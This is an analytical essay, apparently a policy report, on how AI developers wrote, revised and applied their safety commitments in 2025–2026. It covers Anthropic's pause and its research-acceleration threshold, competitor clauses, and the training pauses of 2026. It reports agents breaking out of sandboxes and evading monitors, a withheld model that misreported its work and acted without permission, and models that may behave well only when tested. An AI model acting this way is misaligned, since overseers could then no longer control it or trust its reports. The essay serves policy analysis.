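Anthropic's threshold for AI research specifies a doubling in the speed of progress, but this is very hard to measure. Testing a single model can't show whether progress has doubled in speed. Someone has to choose a measure of progress, decide what pace is normal, estimate how much of any acceleration comes from AI rather than from extra staff or computing power, and judge whether the trend will continue.

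Only Anthropic has all the data, but it gave METR unusually good access between 12 August and 29 October 2026. METR saw scores for unreleased models and information about training, and interviewed staff. METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark results. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the central result, that since October 2025 scores had risen at about 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

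Several estimates from the second half of 2026 are close to the threshold of 2:

| Source of the estimate | Speed-up | What to know about it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's August risk report | "Less than a factor of 2" | Covers the period to 15 July |
| METR's calculation from the private version of that report | 1.97 | Uses Anthropic's own figures |
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 | A lower bound, from September |
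| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 | Leaves out newer, unreleased models |
| METR's reading of the benchmark index | 1.9 | Includes unreleased models |
| METR's overall estimate for October | About 2 | Could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 |

In informal polls, staff using the best internal model gave far higher figures for their own work, estimating on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because faster individuals do not make the whole company faster to the same degree. For example, an engineer who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait a week for an experiment to finish.

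Two honest people could interpret the evidence differently. Suppose the index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, a 1.9-fold speed-up.

The old pace may have been unusually slow, as METR itself notes. If the index normally rises by 12 points a year, the speed-up is only 19/12, or about 1.6. Comparing the current pace with the pace Anthropic would manage now without AI's help gives a similar result. METR's very uncertain estimate is that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration, or 7.2 of the extra 9 points. On that estimate, the index would rise by 11.8 points a year without AI, and 19/11.8 is also about 1.6. Both comparisons are relevant because Anthropic's policy considers both the fastest sustained pace it has seen without significant help from AI and the pace it would expect without such help. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress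 on the messier parts of research.

A more worried reader could answer that the confidence interval extends well above 2 and the estimate rises when it includes the newest models. METR also saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion. Anthropic's policy lets the company count an expected doubling as well as an observed one. On this reading, waiting for the measured figure to pass 2.0 would be a mistake.

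The specialists disagreed too. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but called it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that they had not. But after reading METR's later findings about October, Ajeya Cotra, who works there, wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

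Anthropic's position changed quickly. In early November it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it said that it did not consider that model to have met it, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it said in its prospectus that the company had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". These statements can all be true, because the system card covered one model and the prospectus covered the company's overall progress. But outsiders can't check the forecast, because Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when.

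The public can't check much of METR's reasoning either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify. He argued in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable concern, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgment and Anthropic's.

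The finding did not automatically trigger a halt. At this threshold, Anthropic plans to record critical AI development work, watch for threats from people and AI systems inside the company, and pursue ambitious security research. The finding seems to satisfy the "highly capable" part of the promise to delay, but that promise also depends on Anthropic's competitors. In November the company said only that it was "evaluating the implications".

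Karnofsky could cite this to support his argument, because Anthropic declared a major threshold met nine months after it had made doing so less burdensome. I think this is weak support. METR had published its findings only five days earlier, and a company selling shares has legal reasons not to mislead investors about a known risk. The evidence of acceleration had also grown stronger. Any of these could have led to the same announcement under the old policy.

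Late detection may be a bigger problem than dishonesty. Anthropic admitted in its prospectus that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it happened. If benchmark scores reveal a doubling six months late, a developer that stops as soon as it sees the data still stops six months late. Forecasts can reduce the delay, but they also give executives more room to choose the answer they want.

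### OpenAI's promise to "stop and assist"

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The company was worried that the final stage of developing AGI could become a race with no time for safety. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

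The Charter gives an example of when the commitment might apply: "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI called this only a typical trigger and left the details to case-by-case agreements. Someone has to estimate the probability, but OpenAI named nobody to do that, to decide whether a rival was sufficiently careful, or to declare that the condition had been met. No outside body is responsible for raising the question either.

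The clause was still in the Charter on OpenAI's website in 2025, and OpenAI has not publicly declared its condition met. It is unclear whether the promise still has practical force. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out who decides about dangerous abilities in the company's own models, but it has no procedure for deciding whether a rival qualifies for help.

OpenAI would also give up far more by declaring this condition met than by adding safeguards to a release, since it would have to stop competing with its rival. Its leaders could avoid this by disputing that the rival was safe enough, close enough to AGI, or ahead of OpenAI. They might be right, because the best evidence about a rival's progress is usually confidential. When Anthropic redacted METR's report to avoid helping other developers, it also withheld information that OpenAI would need to judge whether its promise applied.

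## Rewriting the promise before it binds

A developer can avoid breaking a promise by weakening it before any model triggers it. Anthropic's pause commitment is the best example, because the company made it early, advertised it, and still lists the old versions on its website. Over two and a half years, Anthropic narrowed the commitment and then removed it, usually giving reasons worth considering.

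### The pause narrows, 2023 to 2025

In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic said it was adopting its 2023 policy unilaterally. The company committed to "pause the scaling" of its models or delay new ones whenever it could not keep up with the safety procedures that their level required, and it called the pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. The policy itself sounded less permanent, because Anthropic introduced it as a public commitment to a framework that "will evolve over time".

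A footnote contained one exception, quoted in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025). Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a "clearly bad actor" was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help to prevent it. Even then, it would act only in consultation with governments. The exception did not cover an ordinary competitor with weak safeguards.

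Version 2.0, in October 2024, changed both the pause and the exception. In *Silent Revision*, a study of how developers amend their frameworks, Zhu (2026) matches the old pause sentence with a new passage about models that need safeguards Anthropic does not yet have. For such models, the company would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer could approve quicker interim measures if these gave the same level of assurance.

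Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) said the company was "maintaining our commitment" not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Zhu nevertheless counts the change as an undisclosed weakening. That seems fair for the sentence, but a little harsh for the policy as a whole. The summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the general promise, and version 2.2 still included an explicit pause for pretraining. Still, the pause had become narrower, and nothing in the announcement suggested that.

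Version 2.0 made the exception much wider. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own addition to the risk would then be small. The exception no longer required an emergency, a bad actor or prior consultation with governments, but Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall danger and to press the US government for regulation.

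Anthropic also relaxed a deadline that it had just missed. It finished its latest evaluations three days after the required three-month interval ended. The delay was trivial, and Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing it at the time, but it responded by extending the interval to six months in its new policy. The company argued that frequent deadlines had led to rushed tests.

The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records two more changes from the spring of 2025, shortly before the company first applied its ASL-3 protections. On 31 March, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It said keeping the commitment would add needless complexity, because dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat groups.

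On 14 May, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later, Anthropic applied it to Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic called the May change a minor revision to a footnote. It argued that a biological catastrophe would probably involve many people using an unguarded model, and that they would more likely get one through a shared *jailbreak*, a trick for getting past a model's safeguards, than through theft by an employee. This may well be right, but the company could have argued it six weeks earlier, when it last revised the policy. The timing raises the suspicion that Anthropic could not meet the older standard, though no public evidence settles whether it could.

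### What replaced the pause

Anthropic removed the pause commitment in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. It also dropped the threshold for automated AI research that it had found so hard to rule out for Claude Opus 4.6 two weeks earlier. GovAI explains that a model would have crossed this threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, and that Anthropic would then have had to make a case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. The new policy kept only the higher threshold, a doubling in the speed of progress.

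Anthropic's official reason for the rewrite was a collective action problem. The old policy set an acceptable level of risk for Anthropic's own models regardless of what its rivals did, but society cares about the total risk from all developers. If one careful company stopped while the rest continued, Anthropic argued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

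Version 3.0 therefore separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Danger | What Anthropic will do regardless | What it recommends for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Keep its ASL-3 protections or improve them | A strong argument that individuals and small teams are not much likelier to cause a catastrophe |
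| Help with new kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Extend the ASL-3 protections to more uses and warn policymakers about the most worrying routes | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security against state-backed thieves |
| Sabotage by a model with access to sensitive systems | Describe the model's abilities, its tendencies and the monitoring | A strong argument that models will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
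| Automated research | Ambitious security projects, full logs of critical AI development work, and outside review of its reports | A strong argument covering state-backed users, the company's own staff and the models themselves |

Some of the recommendations in the last column used to be commitments, the most expensive being security against state-backed thieves (RAND Security Level 4). The promises in the middle column are real, but they mostly require Anthropic to continue what it already does, study the problem or report on it, and none requires it to stop.

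Two new kinds of document are meant to compensate. A *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets public goals, which Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments", and the company grades its own progress. Anthropic says that by 2 April it had achieved two of them, by launching its ambitious security projects and writing an internal report on how different data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Launching projects is easier than completing them, but Anthropic replaced that goal with more detailed ones.

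The *Risk Reports* must disclose more than older system cards did. Anthropic must say when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models. If total risk is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead by pointing to its small contribution, it must also publish what it knows about its competitors, the benefits of continuing, and its efforts to warn the public and seek regulation.

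### The cases in which Anthropic would still delay

An appendix to version 3.0 contains both promises to delay, one that applies if the developer has a clear lead and one that applies if its rivals are careful. It also contains a third promise, to match any better safeguard that a rival has introduced at similar cost, which explicitly does not require a delay.

Under the old policy, doubt about whether a model was dangerous counted in favour of stronger safeguards, but under the new one, doubt about competitors counts against a delay. To delay, Anthropic needs "clear evidence" that no rival will soon catch up or "strong evidence" that all the close rivals are careful. If it were 90% sure that each of five rivals was careful, and its judgments were independent, it would be only about 59% sure that all five were. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either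 situation applies.

The table compares version 2.2, the last to include the pause, with version 3.0. The old policy also accepted interim measures if they gave the same assurance as the missing safeguards.

| Situation when safeguards are not ready | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Pause | Delay while the lead lasts |
| All close rivals are demonstrably careful | Pause | Delay until it matches them |
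| Close race with a rival known to be careless | May lower its safeguards, but must acknowledge the overall risk and seek regulation | No promise to delay |
| Close race, and nobody knows how careful the rivals are | Pause, since the exception required a careless rival | No promise to delay |
| A model can help design new biological weapons but cannot automate research | Pause until security is stronger | Extend existing protections; no promise to delay |

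In the first two rows, the new promise covers only models that meet the "highly capable" definition. The change in the fourth row is probably the greatest loss, because that row describes the usual situation. Version 2.2 set no standard of proof for calling a rival careless, so Anthropic could perhaps have avoided its promise there too, but it would have had to accuse a rival and then lobby for regulation.

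### Did Anthropic break its word?

Researchers at GovAI disliked the rewrite at first but later came to support it. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise and paused, in which case, in the company's view, it would have lost its influence. It could have kept the promise and later used the competitor exception, which would have given it a reason to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could have dropped the promise openly and disclosed more. They prefer the last option because they think it is better to be honest about constraints than to retain commitments the company would not honour. Karnofsky's point about the pressure not to declare a threshold crossed also supports dropping the promise openly.

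The paper still raises several objections. A pause could have alarmed governments enough to act, but a report that calls the risk unacceptable while defending a launch will not. Other companies may copy the weaker promise without copying the disclosures. Anthropic could also have made more promises that don't depend on rivals, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or a board vote before it releases a very capable model. And if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation than it appears to be. On this last point, Karnofsky answered that sufficient regulation "isn't looking likely".

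The critics' complaint is about trust, because many people took the pause to be binding and Anthropic did not correct them. Karnofsky has since described the old promises as "implied", but others argue they were stronger. The 2023 wording supports the critics. Anthropic used the word "commitment" and presented the pause as its policy's most notable feature. Someone who joined the company because of the pause had good reason to feel misled in 2026.

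Anthropic's defenders can reply that the promise was always conditional because of the competitor exception. Researchers at GovAI say they were less worried than others were, both for this reason and because they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. But the exception is a poor defence against the charge of breach. Anthropic never invoked it or named a rival that had passed a threshold with inferior safeguards. The exception also allowed the company to lower its safeguards in only one kind of situation, while the rewrite removed the pause in others as well, including those in the fourth and fifth rows of the table.

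Anthropic's better defence is its right to amend the policy. It had said since 2023 that the policy would change, and it followed its own procedure for amendments. No public evidence shows that any model had triggered a pause before February 2026, so Anthropic probably never breached the text in force at the time. But the promise did not hold, because the company loosened its wording as the condition for a pause drew near. Fewer people would have relied on the promise to pause if Anthropic had advertised its power to amend it as prominently.

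GovAI's three options omit a fourth: keeping the promise but amending it only with long notice. If every weakening had taken effect six months after publication, the May 2025 change would have arrived in November, well after the launch of Claude Opus 4, and the pause commitment would have stayed in force until August 2026. Anthropic would have spent six months bound by a rule that it believed could do harm. That is a real drawback, but outsiders can rely very little on a promise that its maker can cancel the day it becomes inconvenient.

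### The versions since February

Anthropic amended the policy four more times by July. In April, version 3.1 added that the company remained free to pause in other situations and would strongly consider it. Anthropic said that this had been true all along. A company is free to pause whether or not its policy mentions it, so the sentence added reassurance but no obligation. (Anthropic used this freedom in November, when it delayed a pretraining run.)

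Later in April, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. This strengthened its role, because the trust previously had only the right to be consulted on the choice of reviewers.

In May, version 3.3 raised one part of the threshold for new biological weapons and lowered another. The model must now be able to replace scarce experts, a higher bar than giving skilled teams significant help. But the weapon now need only threaten harm comparable to COVID-19, while the earlier text required far greater harm.

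Most of the revision concerned the threshold for automated research. Version 3.0 referred to a model that could "compress" two years of progress into one, which could mean doubling either the pace of progress or researchers' productivity. Version 3.1 specified the pace of progress, which is harder to double because twice as much research effort does not necessarily produce progress twice as fast.

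The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) then specified that the threshold is met only if actual progress accelerates. Suppose AI capabilities have been improving by 10 points a year on some index and would slow to 5 without AI's help, but AI keeps the pace at 10. AI has doubled the speed of progress compared with what would otherwise have happened, but the threshold is not met because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic reasons that the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration, and a steady pace could simply continue.

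Each clarification ruled out an interpretation under which the company would have crossed the threshold sooner. The company still declared the threshold met in November, so in this case the narrower wording did not let it avoid that finding.

The July version also restricted who inside the company sees the unredacted Risk Reports. All staff with regular clearance used to receive them. Now Anthropic guarantees them to at least 200 employees and gives the others a lightly redacted copy. The company cited its growth and the sensitivity of some material. These are ordinary reasons for secrecy in a large company, but the restriction leaves fewer people able to notice a misjudgment.

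### Competitor clauses at other developers

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in 2023, had no competitor clause. The second, in April 2025, allows the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a system with "High" or "Critical" abilities and no comparable safeguards. The clause has more conditions than Anthropic's did. OpenAI must rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, remain more protective than the rival, and share information to show that it is.

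OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules. Zhu's collection of frameworks, from around the start of September, contains no Preparedness Framework later than the April 2025 one.

Williams and colleagues found in October 2025 that the other large developers took different routes. Google DeepMind stated in February 2025 that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It deleted that line in September, but still allowed itself to lower a model's security if publicly available models of similar ability had weaker security.

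Meta's threshold includes a comparison with rivals, because a model crosses it only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Meta therefore never needs to invoke an exception, which may make its version the hardest to notice in use. Microsoft and Amazon also measured their models against tools that were already available. The researchers found this kind of comparison at six companies, not including xAI.

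### When a rival's carelessness makes no difference

These clauses rest on a plausible argument. If criminals can already get dangerous help from one model, a second company's expensive safeguards may protect nobody. Williams and colleagues break the argument into three claims that a developer would have to establish: the rival's model has crossed the threshold, its safeguards are weaker, and matching those weaker safeguards would not increase total risk.

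The first two are hard to check from outside. Anthropic could not be sure in 2025 whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold, and it knows far less about other companies' models. A rival may exaggerate what its system can do, keep some of its safeguards secret, or use a different technique that works equally well. Commercial pressure biases a company towards believing that its rival is capable and careless.

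Whether the third claim is true depends on the danger. For deliberate misuse, lowering a second company's safeguards leaves total risk unchanged only under certain conditions:

- Would-be attackers must know about the careless model. If 60 out of 100 know about it and the other 40 use only a better-known product, removing the safeguards from the better-known product gives dangerous help to 40 more people. (These numbers are invented.)
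- They must be able to switch to it easily. Somebody who can type questions into a website may not be able to run a large downloadable model.
- The two models must not be more useful together than either is alone. The researchers think this condition is unlikely to hold, since one model may be good at the steps where the other is weak.

Harm from accidents, by contrast, adds up across models. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice harms more people as it gains users, so a second careless chatbot adds to the harm however bad the first one is. Risks from models that act on their own add up too. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%. Escaped models might also help each other, which would make the total risk worse.

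So these clauses are most defensible for misuse, when the rival's model is well known, easy to use and about as capable in every relevant respect. The case for them is weak for the dangers that matter most in a model that automates research. In 2026, Anthropic went beyond marginal risk and argued that a pause by a careful developer could make the world less safe. Whether it would depends on who would take the lead, which the misuse calculation does not settle.

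Standards can erode over time even if every assessment is accurate. If six companies in turn each accept a 5% increase over the existing level of risk, the total rises by 34% (1.05⁶ ≈ 1.34). Or one company may abandon its safeguards and the rest follow at once. OpenAI's rule that it must stay safer than its rival would slow this decline but not stop it, because the rule sets no absolute minimum level of safety.

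Williams and colleagues compare the problem to a worker who is exposed to asbestos in five mines, when exposure in any two is enough to cause fatal cancer. Each mine owner can truthfully claim that its precautions alone would not have saved him. Some courts would hold all five liable anyway, because otherwise nobody would have a reason to protect him.

### How much developers disclose when they revise

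Anthropic at least removed its pause commitment publicly. To find out how typical that is, Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the frameworks of twelve developers and traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions by seven of them.

The first step is to compare each commitment in the old version with its nearest equivalent in the new one. A change is *material* if it affects the commitment's scope, trigger, responsible party, strength, disclosure or consequence. The second step is to read only what the developer published about the revision, such as a change log or a blog post, and ask whether a reader would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

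For eight of the revisions, the developers published such an account. The 392 material changes in them divide into 140 that the account identified, 134 that it partly identified, for instance by naming the topic without the direction, and 118 that it did not identify at all. This gives two rates of silent revision:

- strict: (118 + 134) / 392 = 64%
- lenient: 118 / 392 = 30%

xAI published no explanation for any of its four revisions, so it has no rate.

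Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them elsewhere. Two counting choices make that figure higher. It leaves out 173 new commitments, and counting them as changes lowers the share to about 48%. Zhu's rules also class a commitment as weaker if it became stronger in one way and weaker in another. Without those mixed cases, the 75% falls to 70%.

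Some individual changes bear directly on the promises to stop:

- Meta's 2025 framework said "Do not release" for models at its "high" threshold, and the new one says "Deploy with mitigations". Meta disclosed this. The old text also told staff to reduce the risk, so the practical difference may be smaller than the headline suggests.
- xAI dropped its requirement that a model be dishonest less than half the time on the MASK benchmark. Its June 2026 text refers to criteria with "a margin of security" instead. One of the few numbers that outsiders could have checked is gone.
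- Google DeepMind removed "2x" from its definition of accelerated AI research and now refers only to progress well above historical rates. It told readers that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

Anthropic's version 3.0 made 86 material changes. The company explained its removal of the pause at length, and Zhu counts that change as announced. But the accompanying post did not fully identify 58 of the others, and it did not mention 27 of those even in general terms. One of these removed a promise to keep a list of other abilities that might need stronger safeguards.

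Developers were also less open about weakenings than about strengthenings. On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient measure, the figures were 33% and 30%, so developers mentioned the topic of a weakening about as often as that of a strengthening, but were vaguer about what had changed. Zhu does not infer that developers meant to hide anything, and they might simply write more about new safeguards because they are proud of them.

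The main limitation is that no human coded the changes independently of Zhu. One of Anthropic's Claude models helped with the first pass, and Claude models also did the repeat coding that tested it. Zhu wrote the rules and settled the disputes. The models agreed closely on which commitments had changed, but agreement between Zhu and the two models used as second coders was below the usual minimum on whether the developer had disclosed a change fully or only in part. The lenient rate is especially fragile. It fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%.

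The direction of these findings seems more reliable than the exact percentages. The individual examples are more reliable still, because Zhu published the old and new texts side by side.

The best remedy is for developers to list every material change and its direction, as Zhu proposes. This goes further than the law in California and the European Union, which requires developers to explain revisions. Publishing a marked-up copy of the old text would accomplish most of this with little effort. Anthropic has published one for five of its revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest. The marked-up copy for version 3.1 showed all five material changes, while the company's two written summaries did not convey the substance of two of them.

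## The training pauses and withheld releases of 2026

Developers stopped or postponed training and withheld models several times in 2026. OpenAI halted training twice, held back its largest run and shelved a finished model. Anthropic kept one model from the public for months and delayed training the next. The developer had published the relevant threshold in advance in only one of these cases, OpenAI's handling of a model called Astra.

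### OpenAI's summer halts

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its *agents*, models that use software tools to carry out long tasks. Some of the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI immediately paused research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It soon restored a restricted way of running code, then decided one workload at a time what could resume.

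The company also paused RL training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It used the time to isolate its research environments better and monitor more of them. It delayed its largest planned RL run until 28 August and trained on a smaller scale in the meantime to learn how the models behaved.

During these weeks, Astra's test results gave OpenAI another reason to slow down. On 6 August the company concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had "Critical" ability in cyberattacks, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target given only a general goal.

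OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Eleven days later, a "significant number" of workloads were still paused. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical. Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. In the same post, OpenAI declared its safeguards good enough for release, although it limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first. It released the model soon afterwards.

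OpenAI said the security work had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, but gave no dollar figure. It estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. A company with a fixed supply of computing power would have to cut that work by about 17% to make room for the monitoring (1/1.2 ≈ 0.83).

The monitoring procedure also includes a small stop condition. Staff have 30 minutes to show that an alarm of the most serious kind is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Uncertainty therefore leads to a pause, which is rare in the developers' larger promises. But the rule covers only the activity that set off the alarm, and OpenAI did not publish what must happen before it can resume.

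### Whether Astra's treatment matched the framework

OpenAI has long treated building a dangerous model and releasing one as separate decisions. Its 2023 framework set one threshold for deployment and another for further training, and Mowshowitz praised this separation in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at the level where its current framework restricts development as well as release.

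At that level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet its Critical standard. OpenAI did not halt all development, and work on Astra that met the new security rules could continue after 7 August. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development "as required by" the framework, but the framework requires a halt, not just a slowdown.

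OpenAI could reply that it specified stricter controls almost at once, in the same post that announced the finding. They included isolated test environments, restricted network access, stronger protection for the weights and more monitoring. If that list was enough, the required halt lasted less than a day; otherwise, all development should have stopped until OpenAI had written a fuller standard. On 18 August the company said it had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements in the weeks since the Hugging Face break-in. It did not say when it had finished defining them, so outsiders cannot tell how long the halt should have lasted.

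On a generous reading, OpenAI kept to the wording of its commitment. It did rather better on the commitment's purpose, which is presumably to prevent anyone from developing a model this dangerous without proper protection. Pausing the unprotected work serves that purpose better than a complete halt that ends when someone finishes a document. OpenAI also acted on a suspicion, 25 days before announcing that it was correct. When it had treated earlier models as "High" on similar doubts, it only added safeguards and launched them, but this time it stopped some of the work.

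The two-week RL pause shouldn't count as further compliance. OpenAI links it to the Hugging Face incident, and the framework doesn't require a halt in training after a break-in.

OpenAI based its case for release on its own tests. Astra refused 91.5% of requests that used tricks to obtain forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards would still have to catch the remaining requests, about 1 in 12. OpenAI also set traps in a simulation based on the July incident to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

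The second result is encouraging but not conclusive. If OpenAI ran 100 such tests and saw no attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. A model might also behave well because it recognises a test. Anthropic calls this possibility a "significant limitation" on its own safety assessments in a draft prospectus, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

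### The September pause

In September an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and internal use of its most capable models. According to a company statement quoted by The Tribune, RL training and internal use resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which puts its start on 20 September.

Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out of the research environment. Some reached the live internet by exploiting previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services. OpenAI fixed these problems and cut frontier training off from the internet. It said the agents had found no route they could "trivially exploit" while hiding their actions from its monitors.

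This was a better basis for ending a pause than a set date, because OpenAI tested the new defences and repaired what failed. But OpenAI designed the test, supplied the attackers and decided what result was good enough. It published its account, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, on 23 October, when training had already been running for three weeks.

METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI safety, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have allowed agents to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

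### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, while that pause continued, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes the Wall Street Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more inclined to press on without permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

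OpenAI said this model was not among those whose training it had paused. It gave up the release but hoped to apply more RL training to the same base model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as part of the "normal course" of business, since the model would not have been good for users. He is probably right, so the case is weak evidence about whether developers keep their promises. Customers don't want an assistant that lies about its work or exceeds its instructions, so a company with no safety framework might also have held this model back.

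### Anthropic's halts and delays

In its longest restriction, which began before any of these, Anthropic held back its model Mythos from February to June. Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result, as quoted by the blog Tech Trenches. During the restriction, Anthropic used Mythos with partners to find and close security flaws, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*. Its policy had no cyberattack threshold that required it to hold the model back. Tech Trenches also reports that an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos the day Anthropic announced it.

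Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested Astra might be the first public example of a developer slowing a model because of cyber concerns. That seems true only of slowing a model's development, given what happened with Mythos.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic claimed in August that its guardrails prevented behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Less than two weeks later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier RL environments for several weeks. The likely cause was a series of tests in which its models reached real outside systems. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that Anthropic blamed a testing partner for leaving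 internet access on.

Anthropic first disclosed in its share-offering prospectus, filed publicly on 26 October, that it had recently put off pretraining a new base model for "more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. The run had not started, though some newspapers called the delay a pause. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei said the delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, and added better alignment as a reason. He said Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied by January.

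Anthropic chose to delay pretraining for security reasons nine months after it removed its pause commitment, which could have required such a delay. The practical result may be similar to that of a required delay, but outsiders can no longer check the delay's length or the reasons for ending it against a written rule.

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. If AI improves ninefold a year, a company that stopped completely for six weeks would fall behind by a factor of about 1.3. If it improves 81-fold, the factor would be about 1.7. Those figures overstate Anthropic's loss. Smaller-scale work continues and will recover part of the delay, though not most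 of it, according to Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*.

The 14-day wait announced in the same essay applies to every new model that "advances the frontier". During the wait, Anthropic will not use the model in research meant to make later models more capable, but may use it for work on safety, alignment or security. These two kinds of work can be hard to separate. For example, a project to make a model follow instructions more reliably could make it both safer and more useful as a researcher. Anthropic calls the rule experimental and decides itself how to interpret it.

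Anthropic has also put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it is better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Tech Trenches describes the hold as covering only some newer models.

### Google, Meta and the releases that continued

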